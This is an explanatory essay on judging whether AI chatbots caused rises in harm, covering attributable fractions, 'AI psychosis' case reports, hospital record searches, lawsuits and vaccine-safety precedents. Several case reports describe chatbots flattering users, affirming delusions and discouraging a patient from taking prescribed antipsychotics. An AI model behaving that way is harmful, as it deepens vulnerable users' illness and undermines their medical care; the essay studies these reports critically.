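# How to tell whether an AI product has caused a rise in harm or only coincided with one

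## What does it mean to say that an AI product caused part of a rise in harm?

Attributing a harm to a cause means estimating how much of the harm would not have happened without that cause. Epidemiologists, who study how disease is distributed in populations and why, developed many of the methods for doing this by studying tobacco, drugs and industrial chemicals. Economists use related methods to judge laws and new technologies. Attribution is difficult for consumer AI because a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people within months, and some kind of harm will rise over any such period. The chatbot may have caused all of that rise or none of it, but often it caused part, and the useful question is then how much.

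The best-known AI case concerns mental illness. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used chatbots for emotional support as well as office work. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, describe reports of suicides after intimate conversations with AI companions, and press accounts of users developing delusions. The delusion cases have become known as "AI psychosis", a label rather than a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with heavy chatbot use. The main suspected cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users even when the users are wrong.

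An older dispute about social media raises a similar question. Reported depression, anxiety and self-harm among teenagers rose in many Western countries in the 2010s, soon after smartphones made social media available at all hours. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that social media contributed substantially to the rise. Their most vocal critic, the psychologist Candice Odgers, argues that the causation runs the other way, with teenagers who already have mental health problems using the platforms more, or using them differently.

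### Five terms

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the product. If a man who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day becomes delusional in March, the counterfactual is what his mental state would have been that March without the chatbot. Nobody can observe this, so researchers usually have to use a substitute, such as his mental state in January or his neighbour's in March.

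"Without the product" also needs a definition, because the man might have moved to a rival chatbot, gone to an online forum full of people who shared his suspicions, or gone to bed. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2007) makes the same point about obesity. Weight loss through diet and weight loss through liposuction would change death rates by different amounts, so the number of "deaths caused by obesity" has no definite value until someone specifies how the obesity would be removed.

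The *background trend* is how the level of a harm would have changed over time without the product. If hospital admissions for psychosis were growing by 3% a year before chatbots existed, 3% growth in the year after a chatbot's launch can be explained without the chatbot.

*Exposure* is whether, and how much, a person or group uses the product. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe last month and someone who talks to one through the night are both users, but a study that groups them together will probably reveal little about either.

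A *confounder* affects both exposure and harm, so the two move together even when neither causes the other. For example, losing a job gives a person more time to talk to a chatbot and also makes depression more likely.

In *reverse causation*, the harm or its early signs lead people to use the product more. A student who is becoming depressed may stop seeing friends and confide in a chatbot instead. There is some evidence of this. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. In that study, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards.

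A single survey usually cannot show whether AI use caused a harm, resulted from it, or only coincided with it. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, asked 20,847 people in spring 2025 how often they used AI and gave them a standard nine-question depression scale. Among daily users, 32.0% reached the usual threshold for referral to treatment, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar traits, daily users' odds were still about 30% higher, and adding social media use to the statistical model did not change the main association. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show whether AI use or depressive symptoms came first, and the researchers could not rule out confounders such as earlier psychiatric diagnoses. They conclude that the data are equally consistent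 with AI use causing depressive symptoms, depression driving AI use, or neither.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that a chatbot "causes psychosis" may mean that it harmed a particular person, that ordinary use of it harms its users, or that its spread raised the national rate of psychosis. These claims need different evidence.

Courts have long separated claims about whether a product can cause harm from claims about whether it harmed a particular person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence, distinguishes general causation (can this agent cause the disease?) from specific causation (did it cause the disease in this individual?). Epidemiology deals with general causation. According to the guide, using group results to decide an individual plaintiff's case is beyond the limits of the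 field, although courts have built up a body of precedent for doing so using probabilities. It cites a 2003 Minnesota ruling that allowed a toxicologist to testify to general causation but not to specific causation.

Haidt and Rausch name the other two claims. Their *product safety question* is whether ordinary use of a product harms its users. They call a product safe if ordinary use neither puts young users at substantially higher risk of mental health problems nor regularly exposes them to serious direct harms, such as sexual extortion. This is a stricter test than general causation, because almost anything can harm someone at some dose. Their *historical trends question* is whether the spread of the product caused a substantial part of a past change in a whole population. They consider this question harder, because surveys and experiments run today can test whether a product is safe now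 but cannot, on their own, show what caused a change that began more than a decade ago.

People do confuse the two questions. Haidt and Rausch give the example of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who told the US Senate in 2024 that a National Academies of Sciences report did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent mental health at the population level. They reply that this bears on the historical trends question, and that the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals. Even *The Uncontrolled Experiment*, a summary of their chapter from their own university, NYU Stern, changes the historical question to whether smartphones and social media caused "the spike in mental illness", which suggests the whole rise, whereas the chapter refers to a substantial contributor, which could account for only part of it.

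A product can be dangerous to its users while barely changing the national rate of harm. Suppose that one person in 1,000 uses a companion app, that the app multiplies their risk of a certain illness by five, and that the illness normally affects 100 people per 100,000 each year. Among every 100,000 people, the 100 users would then have 0.5 cases a year instead of 0.1. The national rate would rise from 100 to 100.4, which is too small a change to detect in national statistics.

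A product can also cause a rise in harm without harming its own users. If companies use AI to do the work of junior staff and stop hiring graduates, unemployment rises among people who may never have used the product, while its actual users do well. Haidt and Rausch make a similar argument about social media: once most teenagers had moved their social lives online, they met less in person, which also hurt the minority without accounts. In such cases, comparing users with non-users will understate the effect, because the product has changed both groups. The answers to the historical trends question and the product safety question can also differ because a product changes over time. An early version of a chatbot might encourage delusions and raise their rate for a year before being replaced by a version that does not. The answer to the historical trends question would then be yes, but the answer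 to the product safety question, asked today, would be no.

### How much of the rise?

Haidt and Rausch argue that harm to so many users makes it plausible that social media raised the population rate. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how much of the rise social media caused. That can be estimated with the *attributable fraction*, the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, write it as (O − E)/O, where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected with no exposure. Their example is the epidemiologist Richard Doll's early estimate for lung cancer deaths in England and Wales. There were 11,189 observed deaths, and Doll expected 1,875 without smoking, so 83% were attributable to it.

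Researchers rarely know E directly, so they build it from two other quantities. Let *p* be the share of the population exposed and RR the relative risk, meaning the risk among exposed people divided by the risk the same people would run unexposed. If everyone's risk without the product is B, the exposed share adds an excess of p(RR − 1)B, and the total risk becomes B + p(RR − 1)B. Divide the excess by the total, and B cancels:

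attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

The formula is due to Morton Levin, who also devised it for smoking and lung cancer.

Suppose 40% of people use a chatbot that raises its users' risk of some illness by a tenth, so that p = 0.4 and RR = 1.1. The excess term is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and 0.04/1.04 is 3.8%. If the illness rose from 100 to 130 cases per 100,000 while the chatbot spread, 3.8% of the 130 cases, or 5, are attributable to it. Without the chatbot, the rate would have reached 125. The chatbot therefore accounts for 5 of the 30 extra cases, about a sixth of the rise, and the background trend for the other 25. For the chatbot to account for the whole rise with the same number of users, the relative risk would have to be 1.75.

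A relative risk of 1.1 is an average, so a small overall increase can include a large one for some users. Every user might run a 10% higher risk, or 95% of users might be unaffected while the other 5% run three times the normal risk, since 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 is also 1.1. The national rate would be the same in both cases, but the second product would be much more dangerous for a small, identifiable group.

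The same figure shows why a population estimate can't establish whether the chatbot made a particular person ill. Of every 11 users who fall ill, 10 would have fallen ill anyway. The chatbot made the difference for 5 people in every 100,000, but without other information about a given patient, the odds are 10 to 1 against it having done so for that patient.

All of this depends on the relative risk being causal. Putting the raw percentages from Perlis and colleagues into the formula (10.3% of people using AI daily, and a ratio of 32.0 to 25.9) attributes a little over 2% of moderate or worse depression in the sample to daily AI use. If depression drives AI use, the true figure could be zero, and the formula would still give the same result. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, illustrate the size of such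 errors with an invented population where inactive people are more likely both to have high blood pressure and to get a disease. High blood pressure actually accounts for 20% of cases, but the crude relative risk of 1.83 would give 27%.

The correct causal relative risk of 1.5 also gives a wrong answer, 18%. People with high blood pressure in this example start from a higher risk, so the same multiplier produces more extra cases among them than Levin's formula allows for. Chatbots would raise the same problem if lonely or unwell people are more likely to start using them. The usual fix, from the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen, is to replace the share of the *population* exposed with the share of *cases* exposed, and multiply that by (RR − 1)/RR. This requires knowing how many of the people who fell ill had been using the product, which is harder to find out than how many people use it.

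To read the result as a share of the rise, we must also assume that nobody used the product at the start. If 15% of people were already using the chatbot when the rate stood at 100, it had already caused about 1.5 of those 100 cases. It therefore caused 3.5 of the 30 additional cases, which is closer to an eighth than a sixth. The formula also assumes that the product doesn't affect non-users, but the example of the unhired graduates shows that this may not be true.

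### When a harm has several causes

Montag and Becker object to asking whether AI "leads to" mental illness. They argue that AI use alone will never explain why someone becomes ill, because genetics, personality, stress and social support all matter and affect one another. Nagata and colleagues likewise suggest that heavy, dependent use arises from existing vulnerabilities and amplifies them, rather than being an independent cause.

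They are probably right about the biology, but the product can still have a causal share, because a cause doesn't have to be sufficient on its own to pass the counterfactual test. Imagine 1,000 heavy chatbot users with a strong inherited vulnerability to psychosis. Twenty become ill in a year. Ten would have become ill without the chatbot. If they had lacked the vulnerability, only one would have become ill, with or without the chatbot. Half of the twenty cases are therefore attributable to the chatbot, even though it doesn't raise the risk for people who lack the vulnerability.

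In the same group, 95% of cases are attributable to the vulnerability, so the two fractions add up to 145%. The total can exceed 100% because, as Levine explains, a single case can be attributable to more than one cause when removing any one of them would have prevented it. Fractions calculated separately for each cause will usually total more than 100%. So if a chatbot accounts for a sixth of a rise, loneliness, drugs and other causes can together account for more than five sixths, because some of the cases attributable to the chatbot are also attributable to them.

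The attributable fraction can also miss cases to which the product contributed. Levine draws here on the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, who separated *excess* cases, which would not have occurred in the period without the exposure, from *etiologic* cases, in which the exposure contributed to the disease at all. For example, a woman who would have had her first psychotic episode in November might have it in March instead, after weeks of nightly conversations with a chatbot. The year's total is the same either way, so in that year's attributable fraction she is treated as someone who would have fallen ill regardless.

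## What can case reports show?

A case report describes harm to one person or a few people, with no comparison group. It is often the earliest evidence of a new harm, because a doctor can write up a puzzling patient within weeks, while a study that follows thousands of people takes years. A good one also suggests how the harm comes about.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of psychosis in a chatbot user who was a patient at the University of California, San Francisco. The patient, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis, began using ChatGPT's GPT-4o model while badly short of sleep from being on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to find out whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. Over another sleepless night, the chatbot warned her that it could never replace him,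 but it also listed traces he had left online, described "digital resurrection tools" and told her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could talk to her dead brother.

The doctors had her chat logs, so they could follow the delusion as it formed. They argue that the chatbot helped build her beliefs, rather than only being their subject, as a television or radio might be for another patient.

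A case from London suggests that a chatbot might also prolong an illness it did not start. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. In his transcript, ChatGPT affirmed his belief in a spiritual awakening, played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and cited the chatbot's advice.

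Neither report shows how often such things happen, and a thousand more like them wouldn't either. A rate is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed, over a stated period. Case reports cover only a few of the people harmed, and they leave out users who fell ill unnoticed and users who stayed well. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, and among so many people, some will have a first psychotic episode in any given week whatever they do online.

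### Two searches of hospital records

Hospital records come closer to a full count. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the mental health records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for AI-related keywords. The records ran from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch, to 15 April 2026. The researchers kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and read the remaining notes by hand. That left 73 patients, whom they sorted by the part AI had played.

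| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis | Delusions about AI, no documented use | Neutral use, such as finding recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| In first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) |

Bergson and colleagues present 28 out of 215,712 Vanderbilt patients, or 0.013%, as a prevalence. They say it converges with figures from OpenAI, which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in a given week and 0.01% of messages. The resemblance means little, because Vanderbilt's figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of one week's users and of messages, and include illness from any cause. The Vanderbilt total also includes patients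 who may never have used a chatbot, and the 28 leave out anyone whose clinician didn't ask about chatbots or didn't write down the answer.

Seventeen of the 28 people were in their first psychotic episode, but most of the 28 already had a psychiatric history. The raters also judged how the chatbot had acted in each case. They called it an *amplifier*, which worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, in 18 cases. They called it a *catalyst*, which brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only three. In six cases the AI had become the object of the delusion, and one case fitted no category. At least 14 of the 17 first episodes therefore fell outside the catalyst category.

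Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. That may be right, but the way clinical notes are written could produce some of the same pattern. A doctor who sees a patient in a first episode has reason to ask what has changed lately, and so is more likely to hear about a chatbot. A patient who has been ill for twenty years has a much longer file, with more chances for a passing mention of harmless chatbot use, such as asking for recipes. Age explains less of the pattern, since the patients whose chatbot use was neutral were almost as young as those whose psychosis had worsened.

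### AI as the theme of an illness

The 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use are the most useful in the study for judging causation. Delusions draw on the world around the patient, and Pierre and colleagues point out that technological themes have become common. Someone who would once have believed that the television was sending her messages may now believe that ChatGPT is. If AI supplied only the theme, she would have been just as ill without it, but with a different delusion.

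The Vanderbilt records contain 28 of these patients and 28 whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen. So the appearance of ChatGPT in someone's delusion is very weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. Some patients in each group may also belong in the other. Some of those with no documented use may have been heavy users whom nobody asked. And the six patients for whom AI was the object of the delusion may have more in common with the theme cases than with the woman in San Francisco. Counting them as theme cases would bring that group to 34 and leave 22 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen.

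### Did GPT-4o make a difference?

Of the 28 interactions that worsened psychosis, 24 (86%) appear in notes from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. OpenAI later acknowledged that an update had made this model excessively sycophantic, so the timing suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed. Judging whether it did requires estimating how many of the 28 would have appeared after the release if the model had made no difference.

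Chatbot use was growing during the study window, so cases should not be expected to arrive at a steady pace. At a steady pace, 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in the 57% of the window after the release, and the actual count of 24 would be too high to put down to luck. Suppose instead, as a simplification, that use rose in a straight line from zero at the start of the window. The 43% of the window before the release would then contain 0.43², or about 18%, of all use. The other 82% would come afterwards, so if cases were proportional to use, about 23 would fall after the release.

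Clinicians were also becoming more aware of chatbots. If their readiness to write about them rose along a similar line, the share of recorded cases before the release would fall to 0.43³, or 8%, and the prediction would become 26 cases, more than the 24 that the researchers found. Real growth did not follow straight lines, but rising use and awareness are enough to produce the whole pattern, with no special contribution from GPT-4o.

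This doesn't rule out GPT-4o as a cause. Bergson and colleagues cite simulation studies in which GPT-4o performed particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Such experiments are better evidence against GPT-4o than the dates are, especially as only 15 of the 28 records mention ChatGPT.

### The Danish records

The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard led an earlier search in Denmark. He had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group screened the records of 53,974 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. They searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found the terms in 181 notes on 126 patients. For 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use.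 Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5).

The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness. Nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots, so comparing the 38 with the 32 does not show whether chatbots did more harm than good, and 38 out of 53,974 cannot be read as a rate. The group acknowledged that it did not know what would have happened to the 38 patients without chatbots.

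The 11 Danish patients with delusions make up 0.020% of those screened, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. Both numbers depend on what clinicians wrote down, so the agreement may mean only that psychiatrists in Aarhus and Nashville take notes in similar ways. In Aarhus University's *New research*, a statement on the study, Østergaard attributes part of the increase in such notes to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks the records show "only the tip of the iceberg". Both can be true, because undetected cases make the total too low and growing awareness makes the increase look steeper than it is.

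### How cases get into a collection

The press and volunteers have also gathered cases, and their collections look very different from the hospital ones. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 (57%) of the 61 entries with complete data on severity. Since there were only 36 cases, these entries must be articles, not people, so a death that many newspapers covered is counted many times.

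*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through a form on its website. Clinicians judged that 102 of them described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four of the 185, or 2%, described a suicide.

Neither 57% nor 2% estimates the share of chatbot harms that end in death. News editors are far more likely to run a story about a teenager's death than one about a man who believed for a month that he had solved physics. People who have died can't fill in a form, and their families may not know that it exists. Each collection therefore has a different mix of severe and mild cases, which will affect any list of "typical features" drawn from it.

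Publicity also affects when cases appear. Of the 86 reports in the volunteer collection that gave a date, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 GPT-4o received its most sycophantic update and OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. But the collection's form opened on 7 August 2025, after *Rolling Stone*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* had run stories about people whom chatbots had led into delusions. Those stories gave readers a name for what had happened to them or their relatives, and a reason to look for others. The form closed in February 2026, so people who fell ill late in 2025 had little time to recover and report. The publicity and the form's dates would produce a peak in mid-2025 even if the true number of cases had risen smoothly.

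Second-hand accounts are a further problem because relatives, partners, friends and others, who made 90 of the 185 reports, see different things from the person affected. The two kinds of report differed by 54 percentage points on social isolation and by 38 on loss of insight. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people with a delusion often can't recognise it, which would make relatives better witnesses on that point. They also suggest that relatives may be reporting the more severe cases.

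The relatives' reports are much weaker on medical history. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 9% of them, compared with 55% of people's reports about themselves. Most of the gap probably arises because the relatives' form had no question about earlier illness, so the 9% doesn't show that chatbots made healthy people ill. The clinicians who coded the reports also struggled to agree on whether a case was a new illness. Their agreement scored 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

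News reports can also leave out a person's risk factors. Only one of Chung and colleagues' 61 entries drew on police or medical documents, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. A chat log is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it may not include a family history of schizophrenia, poor sleep or a drug problem. Pierre and colleagues suspect that many people the press described as previously healthy had risk factors that a careful clinical history would have found.

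### Grading a single case

Drug safety specialists have long had to judge whether a medicine caused harm in an individual patient, such as a seizure, or whether something else did. They ask whether the harm began within a plausible time after the patient started the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped, and whether it came back when the patient started again. Its return is the most telling sign, because the harm is less likely to follow the drug twice by coincidence. They also ask what else could explain the harm. The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, uses the answers to assign grades such as "certain", "probable" and "possible". A case is graded "possible" if the timing fits but another illness or drug could also explain it.

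The San Francisco case is weaker evidence that a chatbot caused delusions than it first appears, because every step in it is doubtful. The woman became delusional during heavy chatbot use, recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT after her discharge, and became delusional again three months later.

The patient was already short of sleep when she started the conversation, and she began by asking about an AI version of her brother that she was "supposed to find". That idea may have been an early symptom, in which case the illness and the conversation each contributed to the other.

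After the patient stopped using the AI product, her delusions cleared within a week. But in that week the hospital also gave her antipsychotics and a sedative for sleep, and withheld methylphenidate, the stimulant she took for ADHD. Any of these changes could explain her recovery.

*Restarting.* Before the relapse, her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had again lost sleep, this time because of air travel. Her account had also moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this second episode supports the view that chatbots may be "more coincidental than causal".

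*Other causes.* Apart from sleep loss and the stimulant, she had a mood disorder and described herself as prone to magical thinking.

The case therefore rates only as "possible". Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes an outside neuropsychiatrist, Amandeep Jutla, who thought it unlikely that the chatbot was the sole cause. UCSF (2026) reports that Pierre prefers to call the condition "AI-associated psychosis", which is suitably cautious. The case does support the narrower claim that the chatbot shaped this delusion during the first episode, and almost all the evidence for that comes from the logs.

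The London case would receive a lower grade, and Shah and Morrin themselves call the drugs the more likely cause. The man's symptoms followed a large dose of psilocybin, and his care removed the drugs and the chatbot at the same time, so his recovery can't show which was responsible. The evidence that the chatbot's advice led him to refuse olanzapine is also weaker than the transcript suggests, because he accepted the drug on admission to hospital and refused it again weeks later, after his care plan had ruled out ChatGPT.

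Restarting use to see whether the harm returns is a poor test for chatbots. Unlike a tablet, a chatbot responds differently to each user and in each conversation, and the company may replace the model before the patient uses it again. A doctor also can't ethically send a recovered patient back to the conversations that may have made her ill, so any second exposure will be accidental, with other things changing at the same time.

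### A case with a blood test

Some chatbot harms happen through a physical process, which makes part of the causal chain much easier to confirm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating. He had spent three months using sodium bromide, bought online, in place of table salt because he was worried about salt's effects. Bromide poisoning can cause psychosis, and it may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide.

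The patient's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal maximum of 7.3. He improved over three weeks as doctors flushed the bromide out, and he was still well, without antipsychotics, two weeks after discharge. Almost nothing except taking bromide could explain that blood result, and bromide poisoning explains his symptoms, so doctors could be sure of the cause without giving him bromide again.

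The evidence that ChatGPT caused the poisoning is much weaker. The man said he had read there that chloride could be swapped for bromide, but the doctors never saw the conversation. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning, though it did say that context mattered. His account is therefore plausible, but he was already experimenting with removing chloride from his diet and might have found bromide through a search engine. The blood test confirms that bromide poisoned him, but it can't show whether he would have taken it without ChatGPT.

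### General and specific causation in court

A civil jury has to decide whether a product probably harmed a particular plaintiff, so a finding of "possible" isn't enough. In disputes of this kind, such as the lawsuits over social media, the plaintiff usually has to prove both general causation (the product can cause such harm) and specific causation (it did so in this case).

In the Los Angeles cases against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, the companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude all 11 of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. She allowed 10 to testify, according to Bronstad (2025), *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*. Her ruling, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), applies a fairly low bar. The judge checks whether an expert's reasoning is sound but does not choose between rival experts, and the expert doesn't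 need a published study that reaches the same conclusion. Kuhl quotes an appeal court's argument that the first victims of a new toxic harm should not lose their day in court because the medical literature is incomplete. But she also discusses a diabetes drug case in which the court excluded an expert who had relied on a single trial result that he admitted could be chance.

The first trial concerned a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who blamed a childhood addiction to social media for making her mental health worse. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been "a substantial factor" in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Judge Kuhl refused in June to overturn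 the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and so did YouTube, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

In California, a substantial factor has to be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. Several causes can each be substantial, so Meta's response that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" would not be a defence even if it were true. The verdict doesn't show how much of Kaley's illness the platforms caused, or how much of the national rise in teenage depression.

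Defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Judge Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes, such as sexual assault, from the social media cases. Drug-safety reviewers also ask whether something else could explain the harm, but in these cases lawyers put that question to a jury.

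Population data can help with specific causation if the relative risk is known. That risk must be above 2 for the exposure to have made the difference for more than half of the exposed people who fell ill. Some American courts have therefore treated a doubling of risk as the point at which a product "more likely than not" caused a plaintiff's illness. No reliable relative risk is known for chatbots and psychosis or suicide, so these cases will depend heavily on conversation logs, medical histories and expert opinion.

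*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints from 13 and 14 October 2026 alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, following a suit by Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, so whether the products are harmful in general matters more to these cases than any one user's death. The private suits concern particular people. One of the new ones is about the death of a 15-year-old, according to the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped to bring it. California has combined many of the earlier private suits into a single proceeding, and the group expected the new ones to join it. As of mid-October, courts had not yet considered the states' claims.

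Another private suit resembles the bromide case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If a record of the conversation survives, a jury could compare the schedule with the doses she took, and doctors know that withdrawing such medicines can be dangerous. In a suicide case, by contrast, the jury has to decide what the person would have done without the conversation, which no laboratory test can show.

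## How many cases would occur by coincidence?

Researchers can estimate how many of a product's users would fall ill or die soon after using it by coincidence alone. They multiply three numbers:

expected cases = people exposed × background rate × length of the risk window

The *background rate* is how often the harm occurs in a comparable population without the product, per person and per unit of time. The *risk window* is the period after exposure when the product could plausibly cause the harm. Researchers count the cases that occurred in the window and divide by the number expected from the background rate for the same number of people over the same length of time. Coincidence alone should give a ratio of about 1, and a ratio well above 1 suggests that something is adding cases. Vaccine regulators call this an observed-to-expected analysis.

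In 2023, 49,316 people in the United States died by suicide, or about 14.7 per 100,000 residents, according to *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025). If 100 million Americans use a chatbot and their risk is average, about 14,700 of them would die by suicide each year, or 280 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect.

### Who the users are

The 100 million is illustrative but realistic. *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, found that 49% of US adults, or roughly 130 million people, say they ever use chatbots. About 24%, or 65 million, use them daily.

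These are adults, whereas the rate of 14.7 includes children, who rarely die by suicide. The rate among adults is about 18, which raises the expected number from 280 to about 345 a week. Younger adults use chatbots far more than older ones (66% of those under 30, against 23% of those 65 and over), but this hardly matters because adult suicide rates vary little with age. *U.S.A. Suicide* (American Association of Suicidology, 2026) gives 2024 rates of 17.2 at ages 25 to 34, 18.8 at 45 to 54 and 17.1 at 65 and over. Age would matter for a companion app popular with teenagers, since the rate at 15 to 19 is 9.4.

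The users' sex matters more. The rate is 23.2 for men and 5.7 for women, so if men made up 60% of a chatbot's users, the expected number of cases would be about 12% higher than with an equal split.

Users' risk before they started using chatbots is the hardest thing to estimate. Pew Research Center found that 20% of adults under 30 turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, and some of them were surely in distress beforehand. If a tenth of all users already had three times the average risk, the expected number of coincidental cases would rise by a fifth. People who use chatbots mainly for work would lower the number, because having a job tends to go with lower risk.

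### Why a large expected number doesn't clear the product

The calculation explains why there are cases at all, but it doesn't rule out extra cases caused by the chatbot. If the chatbot raised every user's risk by 10%, there would be 28 more deaths a week, or nearly 1,500 a year, on top of the 280 a week that would have happened anyway.

Chance alone would not hide an increase of that size for long. Over a year, random variation would move the count only about 240 above or below the expected 14,700. But nobody knows the expected number to within 10%, because a modest imbalance between men and women is enough to shift it by more than that. The method is therefore good at finding harms that multiply a rare risk many times over, but poor at finding small proportional increases in a common risk, which may kill more people.

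The press and the courts know of far fewer than 280 deaths a week, but that also doesn't help the companies' case, because nobody counts the deaths of chatbot users.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

Vaccine safety researchers have faced the same problem and sometimes solved it. In the autumn of 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. Some developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The syndrome also occurs without vaccination. As *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* recounts, officials had to ask whether there were more cases than expected and, if so, whether the increase was real or doctors were only looking harder for the syndrome.

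The national public health agency, CDC, used data from four states that had surveyed neurologists and other doctors about all their cases. Because doctors had looked for the syndrome in both vaccinated and unvaccinated people, CDC could compare the two groups' rates per week of observation. Based on these preliminary rates, the government suspended the programme on 16 December.

The timing of the cases also suggested that the vaccine was the cause. Of 60 vaccinated patients, 48 became ill between 8 and 28 days after the injection.

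The national investigation, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979), found 1,098 patients who had developed the syndrome over four months, of whom 532 had recently been vaccinated. It put the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. For 40 million people, that comes to nearly 400 extra cases, so perhaps a quarter of the 532 would have developed the syndrome anyway. Most doctors would have had little chance of noticing the increase, because they would never have vaccinated 100,000 people.

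### Covid-19 vaccines and myocarditis

In 2021, US doctors began reporting myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had just received an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19. Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, reviewed 1,991 such reports and accepted 1,626 as meeting the case definition. For the expected number, they used insurance claims from 2017 to 2019. These are some of the results for the week after a second dose of the Pfizer vaccine, per million doses:

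| Group | Expected cases | Reported cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males 12–15 | 0.53 | 70.73 | 133 |
| Males 16–17 | 1.34 | 105.86 | 79 |
| Males 18–24 | 1.76 | 52.43 | 30 |
| Males 50–64 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
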